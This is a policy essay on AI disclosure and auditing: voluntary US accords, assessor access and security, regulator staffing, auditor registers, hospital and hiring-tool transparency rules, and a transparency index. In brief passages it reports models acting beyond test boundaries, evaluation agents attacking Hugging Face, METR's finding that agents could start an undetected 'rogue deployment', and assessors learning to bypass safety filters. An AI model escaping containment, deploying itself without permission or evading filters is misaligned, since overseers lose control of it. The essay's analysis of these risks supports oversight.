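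The broadest American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises as four layers of controls and audits. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking
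- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, lets each company decide what access the auditor gets. It sends the auditor's reports to the board committee and makes no promise to the public. It does acknowledge that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

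On 3 December the White House announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes from its statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
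| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that its controls must meet. The auditor can begin by reading documents and interviewing staff, but she can't say whether a control is good enough until those standards are set. If each company writes its own standards, a favourable audit at one may also mean less than at another.

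OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Since the Accord sets no minimum for scope, access or time, a narrow assessment may well satisfy it.

### Security and staffing costs

Developers take risks when they open their systems to assessors. Charnock and colleagues point out that the word probabilities that save an assessor so much work can also reveal a model's size and design. An assessor who studies the filters against dangerous requests learns how to get round them, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. An assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. In the worst case, a dishonest assessor could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that refuses nothing.

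Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing the ways other industries handle such risks. A company can give each assessor a temporary account that shows only what her task requires, and log every file she opens. The most sensitive documents can stay in a supervised reading room. An API can let her run selected white-box experiments without giving her the weights. Some newer tools would hide even more from her, but they remain slow on very large computations.

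These measures mostly guard against careless or dishonest people. A confidentiality agreement would not stop a model from acting beyond the intended boundaries of a test. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) disclosed incidents of this kind at two of the company's outside testing partners. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards to show what a model is capable of.

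It may therefore be safer for assessors to test the model at the developer's site than to have it sent to them, and OpenAI's November protocols provide for a secure on-site environment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own evaluation, so testing at a developer's site is safe only if the developer's containment works.

These audits also take staff time. Somebody has to set up accounts, find records, answer questions and supervise visits, and the people who know how to do this securely are often busy with other work. A dedicated liaison would help, as would standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate new ones for each audit.

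Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may outweigh these costs, since companies often invite outside assessors when no law requires it. This is weak evidence for deep access, because most of those assessors had only black-box access, for a week or two. The better argument is that the main safeguards are routine in banking and drug manufacturing, where companies also have secrets to protect.

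Short release cycles are a harder problem to fix. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, while Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months. An audit of a single model that took that long could easily finish after the model had been replaced. Auditors with that much time would do better to examine how a company trains, tests and monitors its models, because those practices usually outlast any one release.

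## Who has the skills to read what is disclosed

Smith and colleagues surveyed AI users, builders and policymakers from October 2025 to April 2026. Most builders and policymakers knew of system cards or model cards, the documents that describe AI systems, but fewer than a third of users did.

| | Users (250) | Policymakers (56) | Builders (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 49% | 53% |
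| Know of system cards or have used them | 29% | 68% | 73% |
| Know of model cards or have used them | 32% | 70% | 76% |
| Gap for signals of the system's confidence | 55 points | 30 points | 29 points |

The survey covered 13 features, from source citations to independent audits. Participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they used provided it. The gap compares the two answers:

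gap = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4 × 100 − percentage answering "yes"

For example, an average importance rating of 4.2 becomes 80, so if 25% of people say their tool has the feature, the gap is 55 points. All three groups rated nearly everything as important, so their gaps differed mostly because of what they believed was available. On average, 47% of users said a feature was available, compared with 65% of builders.

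Skill probably explains some of that difference. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of users said their tool gave them information about privacy. Most products have one privacy policy for everyone, so builders may know better where to look, though the two groups may also use different products.

The survey has several weaknesses. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through an online panel and 110 through their own contacts, and about two-thirds of the participants lived in the United States or South Africa. According to the method section, most of the builders came from the panel, but according to the appendix, most came from contacts. The average gaps for users, policymakers and builders are 35, 22 and 17 points in the text but 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4 in a figure caption. In both sets of figures, users have the largest gap and builders the smallest.

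The percentages also leave out everyone who answered "I don't know". For independent audits, that was 121 of the 400 participants. If half of the other 279 had said yes, the survey would report 50% availability, but only 35% of all participants would have known of an audit. For each feature that users see on the screen, such as citations, at most 35 people answered "I don't know".

Nor did the survey test whether anyone could read these documents. A builder who has used a system card might still misread its results.

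### Regulators

In the European Union, the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. It has been able to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can demand information and, where necessary, access to models. Forkast reports that the office has requested information from more than 30 developers.

Staff at the European Commission's AI Office have to read the replies. Forkast puts the office at roughly 165 people, but many of them do other work. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Those 71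 people, some of whom are presumably lawyers, amount to a little over two for each developer.

The European Commission expects the two units to gain about 40 posts during 2027, which would bring them to around 111. Outside estimates of the staff they need are higher. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures are judgements, but even the lower one is more than twice the units' present staff.

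The Commission also has the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 as part of its research service. Its specialists inspect and test the algorithms of very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. For example, they can tell the Commission how a social network ranks posts.

The United Kingdom began by building expertise. In 2023 the government gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million, and the institute hired researchers who test advanced models themselves. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The AI Office, which seems short of staff, does have that power.

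### Assessors

Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom told NPR that the field outside government consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. It is growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though the comparison is loose because donors may pay commitments over several years. Vals AI, a company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

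The organisations with these skills are still small. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Reaching either conclusion required an understanding of the agents, the monitoring and the companies' confidential records, and few people understand all three.

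Money won't quickly produce people with the skills to read these disclosures, and most people who have those skills have worked with the companies they might assess. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that checks safety-critical systems, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR is a good example because it discloses so much about its ties to AI companies. It takes no payment from them and, according to its *Why donate?*, accepts no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses the companies' models without paying for all the computing, shares a research centre with some of their staff, and says some of its own people have close personal relationships with company employees.

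A regulator that hires outside experts draws on the same small group. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. The contract gives the office expertise it might struggle to hire, but the office may also miss anything METR's methods don't detect.

### Registers and certificates

A bank looking for an assessor has no easy way to tell whether a candidate is competent. In September 2026 California passed two laws that may eventually help. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI.

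The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how little an applicant has to prove. An audit firm must submit:

- any relevant certificates it holds, though it need not hold one
- a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words
- its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

The firm must also assign people who together have the skills the audit needs, but it judges this itself, and the law sets no exam. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on competence and independence by following their profession's standards, which require competence but were not written for machine learning. The state agency that runs the register may later add its own standards of competence. For now, registration would show that a firm had filed its papers, and the website must state that California does not endorse the firm.

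The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor can't assess her own work, and a firm can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. In the final law, the ban on seeking or accepting a job there applies only during the audit, so an auditor who reports favorably on the loan vendor's controls could join the vendor a week later. Her report must list anything she couldn't examine, but it goes to the vendor, which doesn't have to publish it.

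The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", assessors that have shown expertise in judging AI risks. The agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028, and according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) it must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise". Applicants must describe their methods and provide documents that let the agency verify their claims. Depending on the criteria, which nobody has written yet, this could become a real test of skill or remain a review of CVs. Developers don't have to use a designated organisation, but those that do may pay it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

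A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman, whose group helped draft it, argues that without government oversight, assessors would depend on large developers for income and start to approve whatever they were shown. His group has promoted this approach since 2025, so he has a stake in it, but his concern is reasonable.

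The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body must show a national accreditor that its auditors are competent, including in AI. This is a stricter check than California's register, but the auditors assess how a company manages AI rather than its models. A certificate could show that the loan vendor has a procedure for testing its model for bias, even if the model is biased.

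None of these schemes requires an applicant to find a fault in an actual model. Such a test is feasible, since researchers have already planted hidden behaviours in models and measured how often investigators found them. An accreditor could give each applicant a few such models, along with one without a planted fault to identify assessors who report faults regardless of the evidence. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a pass would show only basic skill, but it would still be better evidence than a 500-word description.

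### Reading on the public's behalf

Journalists can explain a technical disclosure in terms most people can understand. SecureBio used a standard form to disclose how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra. Few members of the public would open that form, but NPR read it and reported the fact. NPR also noticed that the press releases about Anthropic's partnership with Accenture did not mention the two companies' other business relationship. A reporter could find both facts without machine learning skills, given time to read and some idea of what to look for.

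Journalists also make mistakes, especially about documents that change. CIO Dive wrote that SB 813 sets out how organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, but the act's criteria concern the assessment of risk, and an organisation can register without checking legal compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee carefully analysed an earlier version, in which a new commission would have set safety standards. Legislators later removed the commission, so anyone who read only that analysis would be wrong about who sets the criteria. News organisations are usually independent of the companies they report on, but several large publishers sell their content to AI developers.

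Consumer groups can test products themselves as well as read what companies disclose. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six services that copy a person's voice and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to copying someone without consent. Some only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to copy the voice. The companies' terms banned misuse, but only a test could show how easily someone could ignore that rule. Weil and colleagues' warning about such groups' agendas still applies.

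Regulators can compel a company to answer. In the Apple Card case, New York's financial regulator could examine the lender's data, which no newspaper could have done. European authorities and courts can read the trade secrets behind a credit score. Regulators don't depend on a developer for their income, but they often can't publish what they read. The public then has to trust the regulator's conclusion much as it would otherwise have to trust the company's, though a regulator has less reason to mislead.

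### AI assistants as readers

Anyone can now upload a 212-page system card to a chatbot and ask what it means. A good assistant could explain what an API is, find the table on self-harm and point out that the table omits the number of conversations. This would make the card much easier to read, if the answers were accurate.

The best evidence comes from summaries of science. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made the findings sound broader than they were, even when asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Suppose the loan vendor reports that "men and women received similar scores in a test of 2,000 borrowers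 in two regions". An overgeneralised summary would turn that, in small steps, into "the model treats men and women alike", which the vendor never claimed.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the texts were scientific papers and abstracts, so current assistants may do better on system cards. But the investigators of the Hugging Face incident also got faulty analyses from AI agents, and they had the expertise to notice the faults. A member of the public who relies on an assistant because she can't understand the document would have difficulty catching the assistant's errors.

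Independence is a separate problem. Someone who asks Claude about Anthropic's system card is relying on Anthropic's product to interpret Anthropic's disclosure. Even if the company didn't train it to be lenient, a model that learned from the company's documents might easily adopt their framing, and nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. A reader can reduce these risks by using assistants from two developers and asking each to quote the passage behind every number. Checking that a quotation is in the document takes no technical skill, but it doesn't reveal what the assistant left out.

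### Educating readers, simplifying disclosures or relying on experts

People who favour education argue that a disclosure is of little use without an audience able to question it. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman, whom Smith and colleagues cite, called such an audience a "critical audience" in 2019. Education also lasts, because someone who understands error rates can apply that knowledge to the next model. But it shifts the work onto individuals, as Larsson and colleagues object. And if trained data scientists misread SHAP charts, a short course won't equip a borrower to judge a credit model. Education makes most sense for people who read disclosures as part of their job, such as loan officers, judges and reporters, because they will use it repeatedly.

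Simpler disclosures suit people who have one decision to make. Smith and colleagues asked the users in their survey to imagine consulting a chatbot about a headache and to pick the three most useful additions to its answer:

| Addition | Share of users who chose it |
|---|---|
| Sources | 74% |
| An explanation of how the system reached its answer | 66% |
| A statement of what the system is not suitable for | 44% |
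| The system's confidence | 39% |
| A label that AI wrote the text | 7% |
| A link to an independent audit | 4% |

The label, which European law now requires in many cases, is the simplest item on the list and one of the least wanted. The statement of limits was far more popular here than in a low-stakes question about the magnetic north pole, where only 12% of users chose it. A disclosure therefore has to be short and suit the occasion. Simplifying also takes expertise, because someone has to know that a score of "60%" needs its margin of error before deciding whether it is safe to omit the margin.

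The same users rated audits as important when asked about them directly, so the low figure for audits doesn't show that people don't care about expert checks. In a discussion group of users, one participant asked who would hold the companies responsible. An audit doesn't do much for someone with a headache tonight, but it helps determine whether the product should be on sale at all. Most people would rather leave that question to somebody qualified.

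If the public relies on experts to read disclosures, it must still judge the experts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an assessor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. A lay reader can't tell whether an assessor's methods were sound, but she can understand who paid, how long the work took, what the company withheld and whether the assessor was free to publish. The voluntary standard AEF-1 already includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. If every assessor answered them on one page in plain language, the public could at least recognise an assessment that was rushed or not independent.

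Simple disclosures and expert checks seem better for most people, with education focused on professionals. The long documents are still necessary, because an expert who checks a developer's claims needs details that a one-page summary leaves out. Smith and colleagues are therefore right to warn against using their findings to justify publishing less.

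## What developers tell deployers, and deployers tell the people affected

A loan applicant has no dealings with the company that built the model the bank uses. She learns about the model from the bank, which mostly knows what the vendor chose to write down. If the vendor built its product on another company's language model, the information passes through one more company before it reaches her.

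Suppose the vendor's engineers find that their model wrongly rejects self-employed women twice as often as other applicants. The vendor's instructions to the bank might read "accuracy may vary for applicants with irregular income". The bank's training slides might shorten this to "take care with the self-employed", and the refusal letter might mention only the applicant's income. Nobody has lied, but the bank never learns that self-employed women are wrongly rejected more often, and the applicant learns nothing about the model's reliability.

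| Link | What the sender knows | What tends to drop out | Who can ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a language model to vendor | Training methods, data, all test results | Poor results, details of the data | The vendor, and in the EU the AI Office |
| Vendor to bank | How it adapted the model, errors for each group | Errors for each group | The bank, if its contract allows, and regulators |
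| Bank to loan officer | The cut-off, past results with its own borrowers | The evidence behind the advice | The officer, within the bank |
| Bank to applicant | Her data, her score, the reasons for refusal | How often the model is wrong about people like her | The applicant, about her own case, and regulators or courts about the rest |

### European duties to inform the next company

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it could cause harm, the human oversight it needs, and how to collect and read its logs. "When appropriate", they must also cover its training data and its performance for particular groups. The bank could therefore receive the figure for self-employed women, though the vendor might argue that disclosing it wasn't appropriate.

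Since the Digital Omnibus, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Article 26, which is also postponed, requires the bank to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. The bank doesn't have to show them the instructions. (Their right to an explanation of a decision is separate.)

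*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) points out that software that explains a model may itself count as an AI system under the draft Act. The law might then treat the model and its explanation tool as two systems, although the bank uses them as one. If the vendor bought the tool from another company and the tool gives misleading reasons, it may be unclear who is responsible.

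A vendor that builds on a general-purpose model also has to describe a system whose core it didn't make. Article 53 therefore requires the model's developer to give documentation to companies that build the model into their products. Annex XII sets the minimum contents of that documentation, and Annex XI lists what the AI Office can request.

| Information | Vendor building on the model | AI Office |
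|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | Yes | On request |
| Formats of inputs and outputs | Yes | On request |
| Type and origin of training data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | On request |
| How the developer looked for biases in the data | Not on the minimum list | On request |
| Computing and energy used in training | Not on the minimum list | On request |

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines these lists in one Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as meant for downstream companies, the AI Office or national authorities. Developers that sign this part of the code agree to give downstream companies the items marked for them without waiting for a request. They also agree to provide further information that a company needs to integrate the model, normally within 14 days. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined and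 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still applies to both, so they must show in another way that they comply.

The missing information about bias matters most to the loan applicant. The vendor has to satisfy the bank that its product treats women fairly, but the minimum list doesn't include the developer's checks for bias or any test results. Article 53 requires documentation that gives companies "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a vendor has grounds to ask for more. The developer can reply that the answer is a trade secret, which the article also protects. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, so a vendor might have a model's weights but very little documentation.

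A bank that buys a finished product doesn't get the form at all. It has to rely on whatever the vendor passes on.

### Thirty-one facts for American hospitals

Many American hospitals use software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or soon be readmitted. They usually get it from the company that supplies their electronic health records. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification scheme for health records software, finalised the HTI-1 rule in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

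From January 2025, a developer had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it provided. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the end of the requirement, these included:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- the patients and purposes it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
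- how somebody would maintain and monitor it.

The description had to be in plain language, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that it could appear on the screen or behind a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the description to a nutrition label. For some attributes, including tests by outsiders, a developer could state that no information was available. If the tool came from another company, the health-record software only had to provide a place to record the information.

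There is little evidence on how hospitals used these descriptions. ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinicians did not engage with the descriptions, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers paid for the requirement and had a reason to want it gone, but the claim is plausible because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert will attend to the patient rather than check who funded the tool.

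Some commenters on the plan to drop the requirement replied that the real readers were the teams that choose, buy and supervise a hospital's software. A count of clinicians' clicks would not include them. If a committee of five reads a description once and turns down an unsuitable tool, the disclosure has worked, even if the hospital's 2,000 clinicians never open it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

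### How the hospital rule ended

ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association, which represents many of the intended readers, asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

ONC adopted the proposal in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, the rule removes all source-attribute requirements, less than two years after they took effect. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC dropped much of the rest, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

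The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups objected that the work of vetting AI would now fall on them. A federal rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had said the source attributes would help with that rule, and urged clinicians to tell developers, "show me the source attributes!" Hospitals must still follow the rule, even though developers are no longer required to give them those attributes.

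ONC also argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the discrimination rule already deal with the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Commenters feared that features the rule no longer requires would return as paid extras. ONC answered that customers probably pay for them already and might now see the price.

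Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) argue in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that the people who build AI systems should do most of the work of making them transparent, on the principle that a duty should fall on whoever can carry it out at the lowest cost. That principle seems to favour the old rule. A developer can describe its training data once for all its customers, whereas hospitals that have to ask for the description must each write their own request, and some won't know what to ask. ONC had good reason to stop expecting clinicians to read the descriptions at the bedside, but it could have kept the descriptions for the committees. The office says it may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

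### New York's hiring audits and the impact ratio

HTI-1 placed its duty on developers, but New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires deployers to publish information. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

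The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 250 men apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75 |

Women passed the screening at 0.75 times the rate for men. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this result and keep using the tool.

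The ratio also doesn't show how many people it is based on, so a reader needs the number of applicants too. If a tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least as wide as the one in the table would appear by chance about 3% of the time. With 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men selected, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about half the time.

When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide differences among the highest scores. If men and women were equally likely to beat the median but men took most of the highest scores, an employer that interviews only the top tenth would interview mostly men. The auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the published ratio may mainly describe applicants to other companies.

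### Why silence proved nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit. The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The students could not narrow this down, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is outside the law if its score is one factor among several and counts for no more than the others. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because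 a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

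The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because a candidate who receives no notice can't know that a tool screened her and so wouldn't know to complain. The city could cheaply fix part of this problem by requiring every large employer to post a statement, even if it uses no covered tool. Anyone could then spot an employer that broke the rule by posting nothing, and an inspector could check whether a posted statement was true.

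### What deployers learn that developers cannot

Deployers also have information that developers lack. Developers test a tool on the data they have, while a hospital using the tool sees how it performs on the hospital's own patients and finds out what happened to them.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2021) tested a sepsis alert tool from Epic, a leading supplier of health records, on the records of 27,697 patients. They measured the probability that the tool would rank a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it; guessing would score 0.5. Epic had told customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that hospitals should tune the tool before using it. In 2022 it revised the tool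 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

Michigan's medical school has people who can do this kind of study. Staff at a small hospital might notice only that the alerts were often wrong and learn to ignore them. Banks have a different problem, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals got them from their health-record supplier. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to run either test, so poorer hospitals probably need a developer's figures most and are least able to check them.

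A government can collect this kind of evidence too. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, is running a trial in six states in which AI helps decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic describes records showing that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of those 22 may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to pass to a person. The gap still deserves attention, because the suppliers earn part of their fee from the money that refusals save. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers without announcing it. The public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the records.

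### Getting reports back to the developer

When one deployer notices a failure, other deployers can learn from it only if somebody reports it. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 safety reports that the FDA had received about medical devices with AI. About 25% described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another 35% contained too little information to tell. A nurse may not know that a device uses AI, so if the form requires only a description of what went wrong, the report may never link the problem to the AI.

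HTI-5 keeps one feedback requirement, which covers "evidence-based" tools. These tools apply established medical rules, for example to warn about a patient's allergy. Clinicians can record what they thought of an alert, and the hospital can export their comments. The requirement doesn't cover predictive tools, whose mistakes are harder to foresee, and it doesn't oblige the hospital to send the comments to the developer.

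Article 26 of the AI Act goes further. A bank that has reason to think its loan model is creating a risk must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the model, and it must report any serious incident immediately. But these duties depend on the bank noticing a problem, and a bank that refuses too many self-employed women would see nothing unusual in any single file.

### Contracts and the small buyer

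Where no law requires disclosure, the deployer has to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements, ask for them again with every update, and keep a record of the alerts that staff override. A bank could do much the same. It should also ask the vendor for notice before it changes the model and for a promise to pass on faults that other customers find, since otherwise the bank could discover a fault a year after another bank did.

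Regulators have helped banks with these questions. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes their guidance on the risks of banks' models, known as SR 11-7. It centres on "effective challenge", meaning that independent people inside a bank should have the skill to criticise a model and enough influence to get it changed. The guidance also advised banks to obtain vendors' evidence on the design and testing of any models they bought. It was not binding, but a bank is much more likely to get test results from a vendor if it can say its examiner will want to see them.

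Public bodies can question bidders before buying an AI system. Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities and found that cities often acquired AI tools without a formal tender. A department might accept a free trial, make a purchase too small to require a tender, or find that software it already owned had gained an AI feature. Questions in a tender document don't cover these tools, so a city also needs a rule for software updates.

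A buyer that asks the right questions may still not get answers. A large hospital group can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a rural hospital that runs on its supplier's health-record system could not replace that system over one unsatisfactory sepsis alert. The rural hospital will probably have to sign the supplier's standard contract, and suppliers commonly limit what they would owe if the product failed.

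Small buyers do better when they ask vendors for information together. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, has written a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete, and any town can attach it to a purchase. A vendor that has already completed one for a large city can send it to a small town with almost no extra work, and would find it hard to justify refusing. The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

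## How developers and outside assessors negotiate what is disclosed

A vendor fills in San José's fact sheet because it wants the city's business. Researchers who want similar facts from a developer usually aren't customers, and assessors often need the developer's permission to begin. Both have to negotiate over what they see and sometimes over what they may publish.

### One hundred indicators

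The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows what happens when researchers put the same questions to many companies. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort the current indicators into three groups:

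- 34 concern what goes into a model, such as the main sources of its data, the pay of the people who produce that data, and the energy used in training.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its size, its risk tests and the outsiders who examined it before release.
- 36 concern its use, including how many people use it, how the company enforces its rules, and whether it protects whistleblowers.

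The procedure has four steps.

1. The team asks each company for a report that addresses every indicator. If an important company declines, the team searches public sources and writes the report itself.
2. Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle their differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores.
3. Each company sees its draft scores and can contest them, correct mistakes or disclose something new.
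4. The team publishes the final scores and reports.

A point means the company gave a specific enough answer. The scorers don't inspect the company's systems, so they can't tell whether the answer is true.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team | 37 | 12 to 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 33 to 85 |
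| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 41 | 14 to 95 |

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. That edition seems to be the latest, as the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) showed nothing newer in July 2026.

### Whether asking makes companies more open

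In 2024 the team asked companies for reports for the first time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators and that the average score rose by 21 points. The request may not explain the whole increase, because six developers were new to the index, two had left, and five of the remaining eight had newer models.

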